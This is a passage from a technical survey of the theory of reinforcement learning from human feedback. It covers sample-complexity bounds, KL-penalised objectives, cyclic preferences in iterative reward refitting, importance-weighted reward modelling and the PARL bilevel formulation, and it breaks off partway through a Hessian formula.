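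Their bound again shrinks like 1/√n, with a factor for the size of the reward class and a coverage coefficient. For each reward function in the class, we can divide its error in comparing the target policy with the reference policy by its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. A large value means that some reward function fits the data well but has a large error in comparing the two policies.

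The target can be any policy, and the coefficient is zero when the target is the reference policy. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the policy that produced the data as the reference, so that the trained policy should do at least as well as the one that produced the data. However, finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is computationally hard in general, so they propose an approximation for practical use.

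Comparisons of whole trajectories are much less informative than step-by-step rewards. Consider a task with two steps and a choice between 0 and 1 at each. Choosing 1 adds an unknown amount u to the reward at step one and v at step two. If the data contain only the trajectories (1, 0) and (0, 1), then people's comparisons reveal only u − v. The best trajectory could be (1, 1), if u and v are both positive, or (0, 0), if both are negative, and collecting more of the same data would not help distinguish these cases. An agent that saw the reward at each step could find the best trajectory from the same data, because each action appears half the time at every step.

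Zhan and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Coverage of individual steps is not enough for learning from trajectory comparisons, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. In the worst case the data must cover whole trajectories, a requirement that can be exponentially stronger in the number of steps. If the target policy is up to C times as likely as the data to take an action at each of H steps, it can be C^H times as likely to produce a given trajectory. For example, if a language model gives each of 200 tokens 1.1 times its original probability, the full response becomes about 190 million times as likely. This is the worst case for an unrestricted reward class, and coverage can be much better for a class with more structure.

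Longer trajectories also widen the range of total rewards. If each step can add to the difference in total reward between two trajectories, the slope of the logistic curve at the extremes falls exponentially with the number of steps, and the bound weakens accordingly.

Asking people to compare single actions avoids some of these difficulties but brings back the unknown constants. If people compare actions only by their immediate reward, and only within the same state, each state has its own unknown constant, so an agent can't decide which states are worth reaching. Zhan and colleagues instead assume that people judge an action by the total reward that would follow if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The best action in each state is then the one people tend to prefer, but this assumption requires annotators to have a great deal of foresight.

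### Gathering comparisons during training

A learner that can collect new comparisons doesn't have to rely on what an old dataset covers. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) gives an algorithm for this iterative setting that handles unknown environments and unknown preference functions from general classes, and analyses its regret, the total loss during learning.

Wang and colleagues asked whether preference-based learning needs its own theory at all. They show that for a wide range of problems it doesn't, by putting a simple interface between people and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The interface starts with a class of candidate reward functions and one fixed trajectory τ₀. Whenever the algorithm wants the reward for a new trajectory τ, the interface proceeds as follows:

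1. It checks whether all the remaining candidates roughly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns that difference and asks nobody.
2. Otherwise it asks people to compare τ with τ₀ several times, and converts the share of wins into a reward difference.
3. It discards the candidates that fit the accumulated answers poorly.

The algorithm only has to tolerate small errors in its rewards, which most standard algorithms can. It then needs the same number of runs in the environment as it would with a visible reward. For a small task with S states, A actions and H steps, it needs about H³SA/ε² runs to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors. It also needs about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) human comparisons, where α is the smallest slope of the link function.

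For RLHF, the number of comparisons matters more than the number of runs, because human judgements are expensive and generating responses with a language model is not. In this bound, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of state–action pairs. Wang and colleagues think the general-purpose interface is the reason so many comparisons are needed. They also adapt one particular algorithm to use comparisons directly, so that the number needed grows linearly rather than cubically with the complexity of the reward class. However, that algorithm needs more comparisons when the environment itself is hard to learn.

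Their result also assumes that answers to a repeated question are independent. This is reasonable if each repetition goes to a different, randomly chosen annotator, but one person asked the same thing ten times will probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings. The Plackett–Luce model treats a long ranking as many independent comparisons, and they suspect that the resulting reduction in the data needed may be an artefact of the model.

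### The KL penalty and faster rates

The results so far are about maximising the true reward, but developers train language models to maximise reward minus a KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues argue that the penalised objective is the right one to analyse. A policy that only maximises reward typically gives the same response every time, and if the reward is for safety, it may always refuse to answer. They keep the usual formula for J(π) but replace the fitted reward with the true reward r\*. They wrote that a rigorous theoretical analysis of this formulation "remains open". *PARL* makes a similar complaint, but Xiong and colleagues responded by proving guarantees for the existing objective instead of proposing a new one.

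The analysis assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a linear reward. It uses pessimism for fixed data and adds strategic exploration for gathered data, with a second policy trying variations on the main one. A hybrid setting combines the two kinds of data. The theory also leads to an iterative version of DPO, which outperformed ordinary DPO in experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model.

The penalty turns out to make learning faster, and the reason follows from the closed-form solution. Let π\* be the policy that maximises J with the true reward. For each prompt, the loss of another policy π̂ is exactly

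J(π\*) − J(π̂) = β · KL( π̂ ‖ π\* )

If π̂ is optimal for a fitted reward that is off by a small amount Δ(y) for each response y, the loss is approximately Var(Δ)/(2β), where the variance is over responses from π\*. The loss depends on the square of the reward error, which shrinks like 1/√n, so the loss shrinks like 1/n. In the two-response example with β = 1, overestimating the reward gap by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.0029, and overestimating it by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.0008, about a quarter as much.

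Much of the recent progress has been in proving this fast rate under weaker conditions. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that about 1/ε samples are enough when fixed data cover only the optimal policy, whereas earlier work required broader coverage. It also proves that any algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to the coverage coefficient times the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε². The fast rate therefore helps only when ε is smaller than β. For example, if β = 0.05, it doesn't help a developer who would accept a loss of 0.1.

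For data gathered during learning, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, without an extra coverage assumption. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles this bound, whereas a bound that grew with √T would increase about 32-fold. The algorithm uses optimism, which means it favours options that might be good given the data so far, in order to learn about them.

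*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies an algorithm that is closer to what developers do, because it uses neither optimism nor pessimism. The algorithm fits a model to the preferences, computes the KL-penalised policy for that model, and samples from that policy. It still achieves logarithmic regret online, and on fixed data it needs about 1/ε samples when the data cover the optimal policy. The paper proves both results for the Bradley–Terry model and for a general preference function.

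This is consistent with the proof by Zhu and colleagues that an ordinary fit can fail, because their policy had no KL penalty and could give the overrated response every time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum can never make a response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, any response that the trained policy gives often will therefore also appear in the data, given enough data. In the failing example from Zhu and colleagues, the crucial comparison appears only once, however large the dataset is. The KL penalty gives only weak protection when β is small, because e^(1/β) is then very large.

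In the earlier case with three responses, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the ordinary fit loses 0.29 on the penalised objective and the pessimistic one 0.02. So pessimism can still help a great deal with limited data, even where the ordinary fit will, in theory, eventually do well.

Researchers are still working out how best to measure coverage. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) requires coverage only of policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model, which is never more demanding than covering all policies. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) compares a measure based on the policies' probabilities with one that also uses the structure of the reward class, and either can be much larger than the other, depending on the problem. One of the sharpest results, the lower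 bound in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), is proved for a learner that sees noisy numerical rewards instead of human comparisons, so its constants may not apply directly to RLHF.

### When the preference model is wrong

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, allow for the possibility that no reward function in the chosen class reproduces people's preferences. Their method first trains a more flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences, which needn't assume any reward. It then fits the usual reward model with a corrected objective:

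loss on the observed comparisons − loss that the auxiliary model predicts for those same pairs + average loss that it predicts for pairs drawn from the reference policy

If the reference policy produced the data, the two added terms cancel on average, so the correction doesn't change the target of the fit. But it does make the fit depend less on which pairs the dataset contains. A wrong model can't fit every pair, so its best fit varies from sample to sample. The correction reduces this variation by averaging over all the pairs that the reference policy could have produced.

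Ye and colleagues show that the expected loss of the resulting policy has three components. The first is the loss of the best model in the wrong class, which would remain even with unlimited data. The second comes from the variance of the fit, and the third is a smaller term that shrinks faster. Their method reduces only the variance. If the reward model is correct, the method gives no gain for large n, because the choice of pairs no longer affects the best fit.

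The word "robust" could therefore mislead, because the method makes a wrong model's estimate more stable but doesn't correct the error the wrong model causes. The paper's "double robustness" theorem requires the main reward model to be correct, along with at least one of the reference policy and the auxiliary model. The gains in practice can still be large. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the method's responses won 77–81% of comparisons with those of existing methods.

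Other researchers change the model of the human instead. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) covers feedback from several imperfect sources, and *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) covers a broader family of preference functions. Wang and colleagues also handle arbitrary preferences, but they have to replace the best policy with the equilibrium of a game.

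### The results by assumption

| Work | Model of the human | Reward or preference class | Coverage | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Bradley–Terry is true | Linear and correct | Best policy | Fixed | Loss of order 1/√n with pessimism |
| Zhan and colleagues | Known link function | General and correct | Target policy, over whole trajectories | Fixed | Loss of order 1/√n with pessimism |
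| Wang and colleagues | Known link function that is never flat | General and correct | None, because the learner explores | Gathered | About 1/ε² comparisons |
| Xiong and colleagues | Bradley–Terry is true | Linear and correct | Depends on the setting | Fixed, gathered or both | Finite-sample guarantees for the KL-penalised objective |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Bradley–Terry or a general preference function | Correct | Optimal policy, for fixed data | Fixed or gathered | About 1/ε samples, or regret of order ln T |
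| Ye and colleagues | May be wrong | May be wrong | Known reference policy | Fixed | Lower variance, but the loss from a wrong model remains |

The fast rate in the fifth row is for loss on the KL-penalised objective, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1/√n bounds on true reward.

For single-pass RLHF, these theorems specify all six parts of a formulation if a true reward exists. The target is the average true reward, with or without the KL penalty. The model of the human is a known link function, and the data come from a stated distribution. The coupling is still one-way. The solution is the policy with the best pessimistic value, and the guarantee bounds its distance from the target. Ye and colleagues allow the preference model to be wrong, but they still measure success by a true reward.

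The theorems give iterative RLHF a target and a guarantee that the recipes lack, and they handle the coupling by specifying which comparisons the algorithm collects. The loop doesn't have to be written as one optimisation problem, because r\* doesn't depend on the policy. If the reward class contains r\*, the choice of responses to compare affects how quickly the learner finds it and whether the data are sufficient, but every well-covered dataset leads to the same answer. If the class doesn't contain r\*, that choice also determines which wrong reward function fits best.

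## Training data that depend on the policy being trained

In iterative RLHF the policy writes the responses that people compare, so changing the policy changes the data for the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, state this exactly by averaging the reward model's loss over responses from the current policy. With pairwise comparisons, unlimited data and a single prompt, the loss is

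loss(r, π) = − Σ μ_π(a, b) · [ p(a ≻ b) ln σ(r(a) − r(b)) + p(b ≻ a) ln σ(r(b) − r(a)) ]

The sum is over pairs of responses, and μ_π(a, b) is the probability that a comparison is between a and b. The data are policy-dependent if μ_π changes with π. For example, if both responses are drawn independently from the policy, then μ_π(a, b) = 2π(a)π(b) for any two different responses. The preference function p does not depend on π, so a new policy changes which pairs people see but not how they would judge a given pair.

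### When the dependence makes no difference

Each pair's term in the loss is smallest when σ(r(a) − r(b)) equals p(a ≻ b), the true share of people who prefer a. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and the reward class contains the true reward r\*, then r\* minimizes every term at once, and no choice of μ_π can make another function fit better. If every pair also has positive probability, any other function that fits equally well has the same reward differences as r\*, so the best fit on unlimited data does not depend on which policy produced the responses.

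For example, suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats C are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Even if a developer compared A with B a thousand times as often as B with C, or the reverse, both fitted reward gaps would approach ln 4.

So policy-dependent data can change the answer only if the data are finite, some pairs are missing or the reward model is misspecified. Enough of the right comparisons will solve the first two problems, as the coverage theorems show, but won't correct a misspecified reward model.

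### A population with no consistent ranking

Three groups make up a population. The first, with 40% of the people, ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst. The second has 35% and ranks them B, C, A, and the third has 25% and ranks them C, A, B. Adding up the groups gives these results:

- A beats B with 40% + 25% = 65%.
- B beats C with 40% + 35% = 75%.
- C beats A with 35% + 25% = 60%.

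Every individual has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it occurs here because no group contains half of the population. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the same form of example, with general shares instead of specific numbers, to show that the fitted reward depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

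If people compare all three pairs equally often, the maximum-likelihood fit has to match each response's total share of wins, which is 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 for A, 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10 for B and 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85 for C. The rewards follow the same order as these totals, so B comes first. Setting C's reward to zero gives 0.34 for B and 0.27 for A. The fit predicts that A beats B 48.3% of the time and C 56.7% of the time, which adds up to A's total of 1.05.

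When the data contain only two kinds of pair, the fit can match both exactly. Comparisons of A with B give a gap of ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 in favour of A, those of B with C give ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 in favour of B, and those of A with C give ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41 in favour of C.

| Pairs that people compare | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0 | B |
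| A–B and B–C only | 1.72 | 1.10 | 0 | A |
| A–B and A–C only | −0.41 | −1.02 | 0 | C |

Every row assumes unlimited data, so noise doesn't explain these differences. The fit in the second row predicts that 85% of people prefer A to C, when only 40% do. Even the balanced fit gets two of the three majorities wrong, because it puts B above A and A above C. A larger neural network wouldn't help either, because no assignment of numbers to the three responses can put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

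The policy can produce this kind of imbalance by itself. If it mostly answers B, nearly all the informative comparisons involve B, and the fitted reward model ranks A first. If it mostly answers A, the model ranks C first, and if it mostly answers C, the model ranks B first. The next reward model therefore gives the highest reward to the response that beats the policy's most frequent one. Game-theoretic formulations differ on which response the policy should give to such a population.

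### Stable and optimal points

The general theory of models that change their own data comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Their first example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default for a loan applicant and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. They then define two kinds of solution:

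- A stable point θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S). The data stay fixed at those that θ_S induces, so refitting returns the same model.
- An optimal point θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from D(θ). Here, each candidate is judged on the data that it would induce itself.

A coin example shows how the stable and optimal points can differ. There are two kinds of coin, marked X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts that a coin lands heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction itself shifts the outcome. With squared loss, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ = ε = 0.2, the stable value is 0.25, which correctly predicts heads 75% of the time for X = 1. The optimal value is 0.333, which predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%, yet its average loss is lower,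 at 0.183 compared with 0.188. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error.

In this example, repeated refitting converges to the stable point. Starting from θ = 0, each round replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume that the data change by at most ε per unit change in θ, that the loss is smooth (its gradient changes at a rate of at most s), and that it is strongly convex (its curvature is at least m > 0). If ε < m/s, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of refitting multiplies the distance to it by at most εs/m.

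They also show that refitting can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Refitting then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable point exists, although ½ is optimal.

When a stable point and an optimal point both exist, they are at most 2Lε/m apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Refitting is therefore a good substitute for finding the optimum if the model affects its data only weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable points can be far from optimal if the effect is strong. It identifies conditions under which the loss that counts the model's effect on its data is convex, so that an algorithm can minimise it directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also distinguishes stable from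 optimal points, and notes that another model may have a lower loss on the data that the optimal model produces.

### What refitting does to the three groups

In RLHF, θ stands for the reward model, which affects the data through the policy. The policy that maximises J under a reward r generates the next set of pairs. The data are more sensitive to the reward model when the penalty weight β is small, because the same change in reward then changes the policy more.

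The table shows four rounds of refitting for the three-group population. The reference policy gives each response with probability 1/3, and the data are unlimited. Each refit uses only pairs from the latest policy, which for the first refit is the reference policy.

| Round | Policy with β = 1 | Policy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 35.3%, B 37.7%, C 27.0% | A 33%, B 65%, C 2% |
| 2 | A 37.9%, B 35.6%, C 26.5% | A 99.7%, B 0.3% |
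| 3 | A 37.6%, B 35.0%, C 27.4% | C 98%, A 2% |
| 4 | A 37.2%, B 35.3%, C 27.5% | B over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the loop settles at about 37.3% for A, 35.3% for B and 27.4% for C. A is the most common answer, whereas single-pass RLHF would stop after the first fit, which put B first. With β = 0.1, the policy cycles through B, A and C without end. A stable policy exists, with A at about 51%, B at 23% and C at 26%, but refitting from this starting point never reaches it.

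The convergence theorem shows why a weaker penalty makes the loop less stable, but it can't guarantee that a real training run will converge. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and even for a simple reward model the Bradley–Terry loss is nearly flat where reward gaps are large. The example also exaggerates the danger in one respect, because developers often keep old comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did. This would slow the cycle by making each new batch a smaller share of the data.

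The point that minimizes the reward model's loss is a poor goal. At the stable point with β = 1, the loss is 0.689 per comparison, if a comparison of two identical responses counts as a coin toss. Giving A an extremely low reward and B a reward about 0.85 above C's lowers the loss to 0.641. The policy then almost never answers A, so people mostly compare B with C, the pair on which they agree most. The loss is lower only because suppressing A, the largest group's favourite response, removes the comparisons that are hardest to predict. A suitable objective for the whole loop therefore has to measure how good the responses are, and not just how well the reward model predicts comparisons.

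### Evidence from language models

Researchers knew about the practical symptom well before 2025. In a 2023 paper on over-optimisation, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained a smaller reward model on its labels, then trained a policy against the smaller model. In this kind of experiment, the smaller model's score keeps rising during training, but the gold score eventually levels off or falls. The result doesn't show how much of the problem comes from limited data and how much from misspecification.

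*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same method to test whether refitting the reward model solves over-optimisation. A 410-million-parameter policy was trained for four rounds, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model provided preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest comparisons. This fits the argument that old data stabilise training, although a larger dataset would also help for ordinary statistical reasons. When each round started from the previous round's policy, training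 often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting from the original model was more robust but left less room for improvement.

A reward model can also keep scoring well on a fixed test while it becomes less useful for training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that updates the reward model using responses from before and after each policy update. When the researchers instead reused the first round's preference data, with labels from the original reward model, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval and 3.5 points lower on ArenaHard, two tests of chat models, although the reward model's own performance did not fall significantly.

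The same caution applies to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which updates the reward model on the policy's responses during training. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with the improved model won 54.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 51.7%. But the benchmarks are fixed, so they don't measure accuracy on the responses of later policies. The method also uses no new human labels. It labels a response good or bad depending on whether the reward model scores it above or below the model's own estimate of the average for that prompt. This can sharpen distinctions the model already makes, but it adds no information about where people disagree with the model's scores. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a related approach, adapting a reward model trained on older preference data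 to the current policy's responses, and reports faster training.

One direct measurement found almost no deterioration. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports the average reward minus the true accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers over 100 training steps. The difference stayed between −0.04 and −0.06, so the reward was always slightly too low and the policy did not learn to exploit it. An answer key for all 25,600 responses in each run made this measurement possible. The result is therefore reliable for questions with correct answers, but such questions produce no disagreement between annotators and so no cycles. A run of 100 steps may also be too short for serious problems to appear.

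### Reweighting old comparisons

Collecting new human labels after every policy update would be expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones and give more weight to comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce. If the comparisons came from an original policy π₁ and the current policy is π, the weight on a pair is

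w(a, b) = π(a)π(b) / [ π₁(a)π₁(b) ]

for each prompt. People's choice probabilities cancel because the policy doesn't affect how they judge a given pair. This standard technique, importance weighting, makes the average loss on the old data equal to the loss on pairs from π.

In the three-group example with β = 1, the weights after the first round are 1.20 for A–B, 0.86 for A–C and 0.92 for B–C. Applying them to the original, evenly spread comparisons moves A ahead of B, just as fresh comparisons would. This requires no new labels, but the developer has to know how likely π₁ was to give each response.

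Ackermann and colleagues use this argument to claim that standard RLHF is inconsistent, meaning that it may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data. Their claim depends on their earlier assumption that the true human reward generally lies outside the reward class. If the class contained the true reward and the data covered every pair, the weighted and unweighted fits would agree in the limit.

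They also bound the extra loss from fitting on N weighted comparisons instead of knowing the best reward model for π. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

W · [ 4ℜ + C · √( (2/N) · ln(2/δ) ) ]

where W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and ℜ measures the flexibility of the reward class and shrinks as N grows. The difficulty is W, because small changes in token probabilities again multiply over a whole response. For two responses of 106 tokens each, a 10% rise in every token's probability gives a weight of about 600 million, and a few such pairs would dominate the fit.

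To avoid this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power η = 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns 600 million into 1.02. They also cap the ratio at 10 before taking the power, so no weight exceeds about 1.002. Weights this close to one can hardly change the fit, so we can infer little about the method they tested from the theorem about exact weights.

The full method still outperformed ordinary PPO. Averaged over three runs, a one-billion-parameter model for summarising Reddit posts won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, compared with 62.9% under ordinary PPO. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three to four points. In these experiments, a gold reward model both labelled the training data and judged the results. Its labels always matched its scores,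 so they had none of the inconsistency of human annotators. In a further test with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of this improvement seems to come from a different change. After each stage of training, Ackermann and colleagues also move the KL penalty, so that it holds the policy near its most recent version instead of the original model. They tested the parts separately in one run each on the summarisation task:

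| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moving KL penalty and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the penalty without correcting the reward model adds 7.9 points. On top of that, the two-stage method adds 1.1 points and the three-stage method adds 4.2. The 1.1-point gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs in the main experiment. Weakening the original penalty improved ordinary PPO but did not match the full method. The strength of the weights made no consistent difference, as values of η from 0.001 to 0.03 all gave win rates between 70% and 74.4%. More frequent refits produced worse results, although they should track the policy more closely. This may be because the value network needed time to recover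 from each reset.

The clearest evidence for the correction itself comes from a toy task in which an action is a point in a square and the reward model has only four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues measured how often the reward model correctly ranked pairs from the current policy. Without refitting, accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. Refitting the reward model with the full weights restored accuracy near the current policy and let training continue to a nearly optimal result. For language models, they report win rates and gold scores but not this accuracy.

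Importance weighting is useful because the reward model is misspecified, but it can't remove that misspecification. It selects the best wrong reward function for the current policy, just as refitting on fresh comparisons would. With exact weights and unlimited data, the three-group loop at β = 0.1 would therefore go through the same cycle of B, A and C. Ackermann and colleagues say that the corrected procedure won't necessarily converge to an optimal policy. Gauthier and colleagues, whose experiments use small neural networks as well as a language model, find that training is especially likely to collapse when the reward model lacks the capacity to represent what people want.

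## RLHF as a bilevel optimisation problem

Collecting new comparisons and reweighting old ones both update the reward model's data after the policy has changed, but neither accounts for how the next fit of the reward model will change the policy again. Chakraborty and colleagues included this effect in the reward model's objective and presented the result as the rigorous formulation they had found missing from the literature.

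Their formulation is a bilevel problem, which means an optimisation problem with a second optimisation problem among its constraints:

maximise f(x, y\*(x)) over x, where y\*(x) is the y that maximises g(x, y)

The choice of x is the upper level and the choice of y is the lower level. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) lists tuning training settings as a common use of bilevel optimisation. For example, x could be the strength of a regularisation penalty and y the weights of a neural network. The lower level trains the network with a given penalty strength, and the upper level picks the strength that gives the trained network the smallest error on held-out data.

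### The formulation in PARL

In *PARL*, the upper level chooses the parameters ν of a reward function r_ν, and the lower level chooses the parameters θ of a policy π_θ:

maximise G(ν, θ\*(ν)) over ν, where θ\*(ν) maximises F(ν, θ) = E[ Σₕ γʰ r_ν(sₕ, aₕ) ] over θ

F is the expected total reward when the policy π_θ chooses the actions, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The general upper-level objective is

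G(ν, θ\*(ν)) = E[ U_ν(τ) ] + Z(ν)

The average is over trajectories τ from the optimal policy for r_ν. U_ν(τ) is the designer's evaluation of a trajectory, and Z(ν) is an optional penalty or prior on the reward parameters.

Chakraborty and colleagues give several examples that don't involve human comparisons. In one, a designer decides where to put a workbench and a robot arm learns to carry parts to it. The arm's reward depends on reaching the bench, while the designer wants the arm to use as little energy as possible. In another, a government sets tax rates to raise social welfare, and households respond by choosing how much to work and consume.

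For RLHF, the evaluation is the log-likelihood of a human comparison:

G(ν, θ\*(ν)) = E[ y ln P_ν(τ₀ ≻ τ₁) + (1 − y) ln P_ν(τ₁ ≻ τ₀) ]

Here y is 1 if the person prefers τ₀ and 0 otherwise, and P_ν is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the total reward of each trajectory. Both trajectories come independently from the policy π_θ\*(ν). The problem is therefore to find the reward function that best predicts people's comparisons of the behaviour that is optimal under that same reward function. To score a candidate reward function exactly, a developer would have to train an optimal policy for it, collect comparisons of that policy's behaviour, and measure how well the candidate predicted them. The standard loop instead scores every candidate on the comparisons already collected.

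In ordinary stochastic bilevel problems, the data are random but their distribution is fixed. In the tuning example, the held-back data are the same whatever weights the network has. In *PARL*, the lower-level solution determines the distribution of the upper-level data. Chakraborty and colleagues knew of only one earlier analysis of such a problem, a 2023 paper outside reinforcement learning. In RLHF, the policy affects the upper level only through the data distribution, because θ does not appear in the log-likelihood of a given comparison. If the data were fixed, the two levels would separate into the two steps of single-pass RLHF.

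Later work has reused this objective. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) restates it as one of two main applications, and *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) starts from it, then replaces it with a proxy that is easier to optimise. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to language models by adding the usual KL penalty to the lower level. Gauthier and colleagues instead put the policy at the upper level and the reward model, which responds to it, at the lower level.

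### Deriving the hypergradient

To improve ν by small steps, an algorithm needs the gradient of G, including the effect of ν on the optimal policy. This is the hypergradient. Write ℓ_ν for the log-likelihood of one comparison and ρ for the probability of drawing that comparison, so that G is the sum of ℓ_ν · ρ over all possible comparisons. Both factors depend on ν, and the product rule gives two terms:

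∇G = Σ ρ · ∇ℓ_ν + Σ ℓ_ν · ∇ρ

The first sum is an average over comparisons, which sampling can estimate. The second becomes an average through the log-derivative trick, which uses the identity ∇ρ = ρ · ∇ln ρ. The logarithm also turns the product of probabilities in a trajectory into a sum. People's choice probabilities and the environment's dynamics don't depend on ν, so only the policy's terms remain:

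∇G = E[ ∇ℓ_ν ] + E[ ℓ_ν · Σ ∇_ν ln π_θ\*(ν)(a | s) ]

The inner sum is over every action in the two trajectories. The average E[∇ℓ_ν] is the fitting gradient, which improves predictions on the current comparisons. The other average is the sampling gradient, which moves the policy towards behaviour whose comparisons have a higher log-likelihood.

The sampling gradient requires the derivative of the optimal policy with respect to the reward parameters. By the chain rule,

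∇_ν ln π_θ\*(ν) = (∂θ\*/∂ν) · ∇_θ ln π_θ

No formula for θ\*(ν) is available in general, but implicit differentiation gives its derivative without one. At an interior optimum the lower-level gradient is zero:

∇_θ F(ν, θ\*(ν)) = 0

This holds for every ν, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ν is zero too:

∇²_νθ F + (∂θ\*/∂ν) · ∇²_θ F = 0

∇²_θ F is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the policy parameters. ∇²_νθ F contains the mixed derivatives, which measure how a change in the reward changes the policy's gradient. Solving for the unknown derivative gives

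∂θ\*/∂ν = − ∇²_νθ F · [∇²_θ F]⁻¹

In the two-response example, let g be the fitted reward gap between a and b, q the probability that the policy answers a, and θ the log-odds ln(q/(1 − q)). Suppose the reference policy is uniform and, unlike in *PARL*, the lower level includes a KL penalty. Then the lower-level gradient is q(1 − q)(g − βθ), which is zero at θ\* = g/β. There, the mixed derivative is q(1 − q) and the second derivative is −βq(1 − q), so the formula gives ∂θ\*/∂g = 1/β. Differentiating θ\* = g/β directly gives the same answer.

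Realistic policies have no such shortcut. The formula needs the inverse of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a policy with a million parameters. Ding and colleagues, five of whom also worked on *PARL*, call this infeasible for language models with billions of parameters. They also warn that the approximations *PARL* used for robots "can be arbitrarily bad".

Chakraborty and colleagues say that existing RLHF lacks two parts of this gradient: the derivative of the optimal policy and the average over trajectories from that policy. They are right about the derivative, but their claim about the average is much weaker, because the 2017 loop already collected comparisons of the current policy's behaviour. So adding the derivative is the only substantive change to the training rule.

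There is also an error in the formula for the Hessian in *PARL*. With a single step, the second derivative of an expected reward is

E[ r · ( ∇² ln π + ∇ln π · (∇ln π)ᵀ ) ]

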